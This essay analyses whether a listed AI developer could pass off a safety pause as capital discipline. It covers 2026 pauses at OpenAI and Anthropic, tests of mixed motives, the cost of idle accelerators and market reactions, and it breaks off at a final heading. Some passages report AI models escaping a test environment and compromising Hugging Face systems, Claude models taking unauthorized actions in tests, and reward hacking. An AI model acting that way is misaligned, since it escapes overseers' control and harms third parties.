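# Giving a Financial Reason for an AI Pause Made for Safety

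## The idea and four ways to explain a pause

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, may decide to delay or stop work on a new model because the model could be dangerous. If the company's shares trade on a stock exchange, its leader will have to tell investors something about the decision, and could give careful spending as the reason. It is unclear whether anyone would believe this, when it would break the law, and whether it would make other developers more or less willing to hold back. No developer is known to have used a financial explanation to cover a pause made for safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed a model in November 2026 and openly gave safety as its reason. The case below is hypothetical.

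### Training runs and pauses

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, work in parallel for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments, divides the work into stages. Developers first pretrain the model on very large amounts of data, which gives it general knowledge and abilities, and then fine-tune it on smaller, more carefully chosen data. Pretraining often takes more computing power than any other stage, and the report cites a projection that the computing alone would cost over $1 billion for some models by 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that recent gains have come increasingly from work done after pretraining and from extra computing power at the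 time of use. A company that delays pretraining can therefore still improve the models it has.

"Pause" below means a deliberate delay or halt in training, using or releasing a new model, whether for weeks or indefinitely. A company can do any of these without the others. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic announced four measures. The company delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, limited internal use of one model pending more tests, and promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on making models more capable. Smaller-scale research continued. Headlines emphasized different measures. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) led with the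 training, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the releases.

This difference affects how well a financial explanation works. A company that has not yet started an expensive computation can plausibly say that it is limiting its costs, though the pause may not save much. The same explanation sounds odd for a finished model that the company has already paid for and now declines to sell.

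Some developers have promised to pause under certain conditions. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, distinguishes between withholding a model from use and halting its development. It cites OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest danger threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar promise from Meta to "stop development" of a model whose critical risk the company cannot mitigate. A developer that keeps such a promise but gives a financial reason for the pause hides that it kept the promise.

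All of these are decisions by one company about its own models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a much broader system of controls, through which governments could prevent any training run above an agreed safety threshold. The phrase "pacing the frontier", common in 2026, also refers to more than one firm. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a whole country or internationally. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), was likewise writing about the whole field when he called "stopping or pausing AI development" infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the same essay that announced the delay. A six-week delay at one company is still a pause in the sense used here.

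### What a stock-market listing adds

A listed company publishes its results every quarter, and its executives take questions from analysts. What they say moves the share price, so investors will trade on any explanation for a delayed model. Months before Anthropic listed in November 2026, Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* said that going public would give the company a legal duty to do what is best for shareholders, and that few people regarded slowing down as a winning strategy. Directors have more discretion than this popular view of the law suggests, but a chief executive who believes it may well look for a financial reason to give for a safety pause.

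The obvious one is capital discipline, which means investing only when the expected return justifies it. Companies use the phrase to reassure shareholders that managers will not pursue growth regardless of cost. Investors valued that reassurance highly in late October 2026. AsiaOne's *Cash is king as investors draw new battle lines* (2026), a Reuters report, compared how much of their operating cash flow (the cash from ordinary business) Alphabet and Microsoft put into capital spending. Alphabet, Google's parent, had put in 121.4%, so it had to cover the excess from reserves or borrowing. Microsoft had put in 68%. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 11% in early trading, while Microsoft's rose more than 2%. Oracle's shares closed nearly 11% higher after it said it planned to cap its outside financing.

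Microsoft, which one analyst praised for "very disciplined growth", had still spent $45.2 billion on computing infrastructure that quarter, so this was not a reward for stopping. Its cloud business had also beaten expectations, while Google's search revenue had missed them, so spending was only part of the explanation. *Why Microsoft Was Rewarded for Spending Less on AI* (Thoelcke, 2026) distinguishes companies that pay for AI out of their own cash from those that borrow or sell stock to do it. Some shareholders also want companies to spend heavily. A manager at a firm that owns Alphabet shares told Reuters that AI was "a sport of kings", and that a company without $150 billion for the coming year should not bother competing. An investor like that would see a developer that delays its next model to save money as admitting that it is losing.

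### The hypothetical case

A listed frontier developer has booked 100,000 accelerators for a training run. Shortly before the start, an internal evaluation gives an alarming result, and the chief executive postpones the run by six weeks. The finance chief had been grumbling about the cost of the run for some time, but nobody had planned to delay it on that account. The company could now say any of four things:

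- Statement A, a false reason: "We postponed only to keep spending in line with returns."
- Statement B, a partial truth: "The postponement will lower spending this quarter." The company does not mention the evaluation.
- Statement C, no reason: "The run will start later."
- Statement D, both reasons: the company says that it postponed the run because of a safety concern and also because of the cost, in that order.

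The pause resembles Anthropic's delay only in lasting six weeks. Anthropic gave its reason, and Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

Statement A is a claim about why the company acted, and the word "only" rules out every other reason. B is a claim about an effect. It could be accurate, if the company pays less while the accelerators are idle, but a listener will still tend to hear it as an explanation for the pause. C leaves the listener to guess the reason. The law treats these statements differently, but the legal difference between A and B is smaller than a careful drafter might hope.

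### Stated reason and actual motive

A company's stated reason is the explanation it gives in public. Its actual motive is the consideration without which it would not have made the decision. The two can differ even when nobody disputes what the company did. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an analyst's essay, calls Anthropic's actions quite understandable in themselves and argues that the company is unusual in how it justifies them.

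The actual motive is easy to find in the hypothetical case. The chief executive would have started the run on time without the evaluation, but would have postponed it even if the finance chief had not complained. Safety is therefore the actual motive, and A is false.

Real decisions are often messier. Verstein (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, offers a way to sort them. Give each motive a strength, and let 1 be the level at which a motive is enough to produce the action without help. Two weaker motives may then add up to more than 1 and produce it together. Verstein does not mean the numbers as literal psychology, and allows that motives may not strictly add. They are useful because they force two separate questions. Would the company have paused without the safety concern? Would it have paused without the cost concern? With made-up strengths, the possible answers look like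 this:

| Safety concern | Cost concern | Pause without the safety concern? | Pause without the cost concern? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.3 | No | Yes | Safety is the actual motive |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | Yes | No | Cost is the actual motive |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes | Either concern was enough |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | No | No | The company needed both |

The first row is the hypothetical case. In the third row, removing either concern alone would not change the decision, so a strict reading of the definition absurdly implies that the company had no actual motive, when it had two sufficient reasons. A leader looking for cover would prefer this case, because "we postponed to keep spending in line with returns" would be a true but incomplete explanation. It would still be false to say that this was the only reason. In the fourth row, a purely financial explanation is less accurate, because the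 cost alone would never have stopped the run.

Under the but-for test, a motive counts only if the outcome would have been different without it. Verstein's *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence* (2018) gives the example of a boss who fires someone both for poor work and out of illegal prejudice, and who loses in court only if the prejudice changed the outcome. By Verstein's count, this is one of four tests that cover almost every field of law. Under the others, what matters is whether the suspect motive was the stronger one, the only one, or present at all. The tests can give different results. In the fourth row, safety is the stronger motive, both concerns pass the but-for test, and neither was the only one. None of the four settles whether a company has misled its investors, because that depends on what its words led them to believe. But it is hard to judge whether an explanation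 is false without first knowing what the company should have said.

It also matters when the company noticed the saving. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, a 1989 employment case that Verstein cites, the leading opinion at the US Supreme Court identified an employer's motives by the reasons it would have given if asked at the moment of decision and answering truthfully. By that standard, a saving that the finance chief discovers a week after the postponement is a welcome side effect, and the company cannot later give it as a reason. If cost played no part in the decision, statement D is inaccurate as well as A, and the company should say instead that it postponed the run for safety and expects to spend less as a result.

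When an organisation acts, it can also be unclear whose motive counts, and the complications "grow geometrically", in Verstein's phrase. The chief executive may have been thinking of the evaluation and the finance chief of the bill, while a director who approved the delay may have been thinking of both. An outsider would have to reconstruct these motives from minutes, messages and the order of events. In the hypothetical case the chief executive decided alone, which is probably simpler than a real case would be.

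### Why a leader might or might not want a financial reason

Shareholders who worry about overspending may welcome A or B, whereas news of an alarming evaluation would give them a new worry. The leader may also fear setting off a panic well beyond the company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimated that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on the AI story. *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*, a piece of fiction posted online, imagines a panic in which trading in the company's shares freezes, analysts expect them to lose 50–70% of their value, and a bank analyst wonders why the company "really" paused. The story is evidence that people have this fear, but not evidence of how likely a panic is.

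A safety explanation also invites political attack. Stratechery describes cynics asking why Anthropic would release another model if one of its models was so dangerous, and why it would fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. Citing a budget decision gives such critics less to object to. It also avoids a frank account of the evaluation, which might show attackers where a model or its safeguards are weak, or unsettle customers who use the company's existing models.

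The most interesting motive is to make it easier for rivals to slow down too. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition which, according to Axios, acknowledged that no lab could risk slowing down alone. A leader who gives a financial reason might hope that other developers will follow, since they could copy a spending decision without admitting that their own models are dangerous. Their shareholders might even press them to copy it.

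However, the explanation may be unlawful, most clearly in the case of A. The evaluators know why the run stopped, and if one of them reveals it, the company will have to explain both the danger and the cover story. Investors may not believe the explanation, or they may believe it and ask to see the savings. Rivals may conclude that the company is short of money and speed up their own work.

A disguised pause also does little to help anyone arrange a joint one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions to slow down. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had said in June it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If a developer gives a financial reason for a safety pause, the others have no sign that it is holding back for safety, and so no reason to count the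 delay as its part in a joint pause.

Finally, being candid may do less harm than the leader fears. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the open after the company announced its delay and the safety reason for it. This is weak evidence, since it covers only one morning's trading in one newly listed stock.

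## How AI developers explained their delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work on new models in 2026, and both cited safety. Google, Meta and xAI also had delays, which they explained as technical. None of the five companies cited careful spending. OpenAI remained private, and Anthropic was private until 19 November, so the delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is the only one in which a listed company had to explain a safety pause to the market.

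### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI first explained its delay through the press. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was holding back an upcoming model, Astra, because of what it might be able to do in cyberattacks. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration its plans. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that promise in February.

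OpenAI gave two main reasons in a fuller account published on its website on 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The first was preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. The second was that in July, other OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

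Right after that incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It gradually resumed this work under stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.) The largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August. In a later post about Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had held back certain larger runs for longer than the two weeks reported in headlines.

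OpenAI wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. A second halt, in September, lasted 11 days, and OpenAI said that this one did real harm to its competitive position. OpenAI did not present any of this as a saving, whereas a company that wanted to pass off a pause as capital discipline would have to tell investors that pausing saved money.

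OpenAI may have paused partly to keep its researchers. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. He also said the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Keeping staff is a commercial reason as well as a safety one, so if it influenced the decision, OpenAI's explanation was incomplete, though not false. But Freedman is an outsider, and his opinion does not show what OpenAI's leaders had in mind.

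### Anthropic's pause before its listing

In mid-August, a few days before OpenAI's post, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. But on 1 September it disclosed that it had paused some training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it did so because of incidents during tests deliberately run without the models' normal cyber safeguards. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and put pretraining researchers on security and safeguard work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause.

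Eight weeks later Anthropic had to describe itself to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal market regulator. The main part is the prospectus, which describes the company's business and its risks. On the cover, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

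Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) highlighted the delay on the day of the filing. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to improve its safeguards against theft of the model's weights, which would give the thief the model itself. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. It added that its directors' duties to the public purpose might conflict with financial performance and lower the value of the shares.

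### Was it the same delay?

The prospectus could be read as an early notice of the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, because "more than a month" and "at least six weeks" are compatible and both delays were meant to protect model weights.

The dates fit the November delay less well. Rojas reports that it moved the start of pretraining from November to January. The original start date had therefore not arrived by 26 October, but press accounts of the prospectus describe a delay that had already happened. They also mention only the theft of weights, while Amodei named alignment as well. The pause disclosed on 1 September fits the description of a past delay better, since Anthropic had pretraining researchers doing security work at the time.

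An earlier delay is therefore the more likely reading, but the evidence is not conclusive. Anthropic could have decided by late October to postpone the November run and written about that decision as something it had already done. If so, people who bought shares in the offering had some notice of the delay. If there were two delays, investors learned of the second 11 days after trading began, which could matter in a dispute over the prospectus.

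### Did the prospectus play down safety?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought that Anthropic had toned itself down for investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the company wanted to claim a grand mission but also "sound as much as possible like a normal company", and so played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

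The passage on the delay counts somewhat against this reading. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had delayed a frontier model for more than a month and that safety measures might cost it revenue. But a risk warning is easy to miss. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, counted 94 pages of risks in the filing, and Mowshowitz complained that much of the text in such filings is repetitive boilerplate. An investor could have read all of it and still not expected the chief executive to postpone the next big run within five weeks.

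Anthropic then did so without waiting for its rivals. Either the prospectus understated how far the company would go alone, as Mowshowitz suspected, or the company changed its mind, or it did not consider six weeks much of a sacrifice. Amodei claimed in the November essay that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz was only partly persuaded. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious.

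If Mowshowitz is right about the tone, the prospectus is the documented case closest to the hypothetical one, though the resemblance is weak. He accuses Anthropic of putting too little emphasis on safety when it addressed investors, not of inventing a financial reason for the delay. In the prospectus, Anthropic gave security as the reason.

### The November announcement

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The offering raised a record $81 billion, according to Ortutay. The delay became public on 30 November in an essay on Amodei's personal website.

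Anthropic's stated reason for the delay was to improve the security of the model weights and the model's alignment. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. According to a footnote, smaller-scale research in the meantime would let the company "make up some (but far from all) of the delay".

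In September, well before the company had public shareholders, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". After that essay, and with $81 billion newly raised, the company would have struggled to convince people in November that a delay was for budgetary reasons.

A company can benefit from claiming a safety motive for a delay, just as it can from claiming a financial one. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its market debut, Nolan reports, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. A delay for safety was a useful answer to these critics. The stated reason may still be true, and the transfer of more than 100 staff is the sort of step one would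 expect if it was.

### How the shares moved

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day of the announcement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), they closed up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares listed on that exchange, rose 1.45%. The next day they gained roughly another 4%, a figure calculated from two reports. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, gives Monday's closing price. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, gives a price and a percentage change for Wednesday that imply a Tuesday close near $110.80.

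AI shares fell before Anthropic announced its delay, so the fall cannot have been a reaction to it. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). They dropped more than 10% on the second day as a sell-off in AI stocks spread (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, 2026). The following week they touched $73.85, well below the offer price.

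It is hard to tell how much of the rise on 30 November was due to the delay. Economists usually approach such questions with an event study, which estimates from past trading how a share normally moves with the market and treats the rest of that day's movement as the effect of the news. Anthropic had traded for only six days, which is far too short a record for that. A cruder method is to subtract the Nasdaq's gain, which leaves about 14 percentage points. But on the previous trading day, Friday 27 November, the shares had beaten the Nasdaq by nearly 9 points without any news of a delay, rising 10.98% while the index rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

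Expectations of an announcement about encryption may also have affected prices on 30 November. Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, and according to AiSeek the New York Post reported that investors were expecting an announcement. The rumours had some basis, since Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. 24/7 Wall St. listed two internet security companies among the biggest winners on 30 November, Cloudflare (up 11.0%) and Palo Alto Networks (up 10.2%), and a six-week delay at Anthropic does not obviously explain their gains.

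So the share price does not show that investors welcomed the pause. The delay may have pulled the price down a little while the rumours pushed it up more. But the figures do rule out a panic over a safety explanation in this case. Two days later, by Moadel's count, 14 of the 17 analysts covering the company recommended buying the shares and none recommended selling. Amodei had said that no specific incident lay behind the delay, so a company that paused because of an alarming evaluation might fare worse.

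### OpenAI's postponed share offering

OpenAI had also been preparing to sell shares. When Anthropic filed its confidential draft in June, CBS News reported that analysts thought OpenAI might announce its own offering that year. By late October, Parekh wrote, observers expected the offering in 2027. Safety was reportedly one reason for the delay.

The decision to put off the offering was financial and the reported reason was safety, which is the reverse of what is usually suspected. The reason is believable. A private company can halt its largest training run without affecting a share price, and OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August, which made it an awkward time to describe them in a prospectus. But a company might equally delay an offering because it expects a better price later, and cite safety because it sounds more respectable. A reported reason is also weaker evidence than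 a public statement by the company, because it is harder to know who supplied it and how much else went into the decision.

### Delays with technical explanations

Late models at Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had more ordinary explanations between them: weak performance, rebuilt software and power failures. Meta is a listed company, as are Google's parent, Alphabet, and xAI's parent, SpaceX, which listed in June. If the explanations are accurate, these delays were not pauses of the kind discussed here, because nobody chose to hold a model back as a precaution.

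There is no evidence that any of these explanations was false, but an outsider could not easily check them. Testing a stated reason requires knowing what the company would have done without it, and the public sees only that a model arrived late. To check a claim of weak performance, an outsider would need the model's internal test scores and the standard it had to meet before release. The company keeps both private and can change the standard at any time. The evidence for a software rebuild is in private code and engineers' messages. A power failure is easier to confirm because the utility will know of it, but confirming it doesn't prove that the model would otherwise have been on time. The eventual release doesn't help much either, because a company that spent the extra months fixing a weak model and one that spent them making a dangerous model safer would both release a better model late.

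Performance and safety reasons for a delay can also overlap. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a model finding ways to score highly in training without achieving the intended outcome. A coding model that does this is misaligned, and it is also a poor product because users can't rely on its work. If it were delayed, one manager could honestly attribute the delay to weak performance and another to a safety problem.

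There is some reason to believe the technical explanations. Large engineering projects often run late for such reasons, and a company that wanted a cover story could find one less embarrassing than admitting that its flagship model is not good enough.

The listed companies mostly gave technical reasons for their delays, while OpenAI and Anthropic, still private for most of the year, cited safety. The sample is much too small to show that a stock-market listing discourages talk of danger, and Anthropic's November announcement is a counterexample. OpenAI and Anthropic also had public safety promises to live up to, and the other three may simply have had technical problems.

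| Company | Action in 2026 | Stated reason | Listed at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August: slowed Astra's release, paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold | Possible critical cyber capabilities; the Hugging Face incident | No |
| OpenAI | September: 11-day halt | Safety, at a cost to its competitive position | No |
| OpenAI | Postponed its share offering, now expected in 2027 | Safety, reported as one reason | No |
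| Anthropic | Paused some training (disclosed 1 September) | Unauthorized actions by Claude models in tests | No |
| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining by more than a month (disclosed 26 October; probably not the November delay) | Protecting model weights from theft | No, but it was applying to list |
| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January (announced 30 November) | Security of model weights; alignment | Yes, since 19 November |
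| Google, Meta, xAI | Late models | Between them: weak performance, rebuilt software, power failures | Google (through Alphabet) and Meta, yes; xAI through SpaceX, since June |

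## Whether a pause saves money and whether investors would believe it

If the hypothetical company says that it postponed its run "only to keep spending in line with returns", investors will expect the delay to save a worthwhile amount. A six-week delay would usually save very little, because the company has already paid for, or committed to pay for, most of what the run would use.

### What a developer can still decide not to spend

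A developer that has not yet ordered a data centre can save the full price by not ordering it. Once it has bought accelerators, leaving them idle does not recover what it spent on them. Long cloud computing contracts, under which a developer rents machines in another company's data centres, can be almost as binding, because the developer may have to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to the amended prospectus of 2 November quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Spread evenly, the $70.7 billion is about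 $8.1 billion every six weeks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that at least $475 billion of the commitments in the October prospectus were for cloud computing, and that Anthropic owes much of that however little its customers use its models.

Some of Anthropic's spending was more flexible. In the third quarter of 2026 the company had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. On those figures, cutting short-term computing by 11–12% would have eliminated the loss, provided the cut didn't reduce revenue. A pause that lets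 a developer drop expensive short-term rentals could therefore visibly improve its results.

Anthropic could not have claimed to be short of cash, though. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Before its record share offering, the company still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, Mowshowitz noted.

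### Six weeks with the accelerators switched off

The inputs in this example are illustrative and do not come from any company's accounts. Suppose the hypothetical company owns its 100,000 accelerators, paid $35,000 for each, and writes off the cost evenly over four years. (Writing off, or depreciation, means recording part of the purchase price as an expense in each year of use.)

- Purchase price: 100,000 × $35,000 = $3.5 billion
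- Depreciation per year: $3.5 billion ÷ 4 = $875 million
- Depreciation in six weeks: $875 million × 6/52 ≈ $101 million

The accelerators lose this value whether the company uses them or not. What it can save is electricity. Suppose the whole installation draws 140 megawatts and power costs $60 per megawatt-hour:

- Electricity in six weeks: 140 megawatts × 1,008 hours = 141,120 megawatt-hours
- Saving: 141,120 × $60 ≈ $8.5 million

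The company therefore wastes six weeks of equipment use, which costs it $101 million in depreciation, and saves $8.5 million. Part of that saving is only deferred, because the run will need just as much electricity when it starts. Statement B, that the postponement will lower spending this quarter, would be accurate, but the amount is tiny for a company of this kind. It is about 0.05% of Anthropic's third-quarter operating expenses, which were $17.5 billion.

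The explanation also fails under different assumptions. Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. Spreading the cost of the accelerators over six years lowers the depreciation during the pause to about $67 million, still eight times the saving on power. Doubling the electricity price raises the saving to only $17 million. If the company rents the accelerators on a long contract, it pays rent instead of bearing depreciation, and any saving on electricity may go to the data centre's owner.

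A safety pause can also bring new costs. While OpenAI's largest run was on hold, the company ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company said it would not pass the cost of its new monitoring on to customers. A pause with these added costs would be hard to present as a way to save money.

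### Using the accelerators for something else

If customers were waiting, the company would be foolish to leave $3.5 billion of equipment idle, because it could use the accelerators to answer their requests until the run starts. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense, according to the research firm Sacra. At the same ratio, $109 million of depreciation and power would bring in about $188 million of revenue over the six weeks. This is a crude estimate, since Anthropic's expense includes research as well as serving customers, and the extra revenue depends on unmet demand. Such demand was plausible in autumn 2026, as Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply".

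The company could also use the accelerators in place of machines it rents at short notice, or change its plans for buying more because of the pause. The table adds two more made-up inputs, a rental price of $3 per accelerator per hour and an interest rate of 5% a year.

| What the company does | Calculation | Financial effect |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the accelerators off | 141,120 megawatt-hours × $60 | Saves about $8.5 million |
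| Serves more customers | $109 million × 1.72 | Earns about $188 million in revenue |
| Stops renting 100,000 other accelerators for six weeks | 100,000 × 1,008 hours × $3 | Saves about $302 million |
| Pays for an order of 100,000 more accelerators six weeks later | $3.5 billion × 5% × 6/52 | Saves about $20 million in interest |
| Cancels that order | 100,000 × $35,000 | Avoids spending $3.5 billion |

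Cancelling the order saves about 400 times as much as switching off the accelerators, but a company that plans to start its run in six weeks has little reason to cancel because it probably still needs the machines. The largest savings come with a long or indefinite pause, when the developer can change what it builds next.

Any saving or revenue that the company finds only after deciding to pause is still a side effect, not its reason.

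### What the largest companies planned to spend

Investors would also compare the explanation with what other companies were doing. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked how four of the largest spenders changed their guidance, or published forecasts, for capital spending in 2026. The figures are in billions of dollars:

| Forecast as of | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
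|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | Over 140 (estimate) | Over 640 |
| July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thought the four would probably spend a trillion dollars between them that year, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". A developer that cut back for financial reasons would stand out, and investors would want to know what it knew that the others didn't.

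Microsoft did lower its forecast by $5 billion between July and October, but the reason was late delivery of capacity by outside suppliers, not capital discipline. Analysts follow these numbers closely. Microsoft's spending in the quarter was below their predictions, and Hood explained the shortfall on the earnings call. The hypothetical company would be in the awkward position of having to say that it had saved only about $8.5 million and was not lowering its forecast for the year.

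If nobody asked, the published accounts alone might not reveal that the financial reason was not the real one. They combine the depreciation and electricity for one training run with those for the whole business, so an outsider could not easily calculate the saving. An outsider would much more easily notice if the company raised its spending forecast or signed another large computing contract soon after saying it was pausing to save money.

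### How shares moved when companies reported their spending

Share price moves after the October results seem at first to show that investors punish heavy spending and reward restraint. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its results, the company's worst trading day ever. Amazon's fell roughly 7% late that same day. Microsoft's rose about 4% in after-hours trading, just after it gave a lower spending forecast.

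But Alphabet and Amazon had left their 2026 forecasts unchanged, so investors were not reacting to an increase. Both had also missed analysts' expectations for revenue and earnings, whereas Microsoft had beaten them. After their initial rise, Microsoft's shares ended the next day's trading down 0.2%, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026).

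Meta's case is a closer test of how investors react to an increase, because the company had raised the bottom of its forecast range by $5 billion. By 30 October its shares had fallen about 10% since its results, but again the results contained much other news. Oracle's shares rose nearly 11% after it said it planned to cap outside financing, which is better evidence that investors welcomed restraint. But this was restraint in raising money, and a company can borrow less without delaying a model.

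These cases make it plausible that investors in autumn 2026 would have liked to hear about capital discipline from a company whose business was otherwise doing well. They don't show that a spending cut by itself raises a share price.

### The autumn sell-off

AI shares fell sharply a week later. On 5 November, two days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, leaving it nearly 12% below its 6 October record, according to *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Investors already doubted that companies would earn enough from their enormous spending on AI. Voters had now backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centres, so investors also worried that local opposition and new rules would stop companies from building them. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff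 since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) described a panic that the AI boom might end prematurely.

Announcing capital discipline would ease doubts about overspending but reinforce the fear that the boom was ending. The losses on 5 November were largest among companies that sell to the builders of data centres or rent out computing power on borrowed money. An index of chip makers fell 12%, Nebius, which rents out AI computing, fell 15%, and its larger competitor CoreWeave fell 10%. Amazon and Alphabet, which do much of the building, fell only 2.2% each, and the largest cloud companies had not fallen with other AI shares the day before. Investors may have reasoned that the big builders would at least save money if they built less. But these companies also have large businesses outside AI, which could explain the difference just as well.

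Political limits on data centres would restrict many companies at once. Shareholders have more reason to worry about lost sales when a developer pauses alone, because its rivals can carry on.

### When thrift looks like bad news

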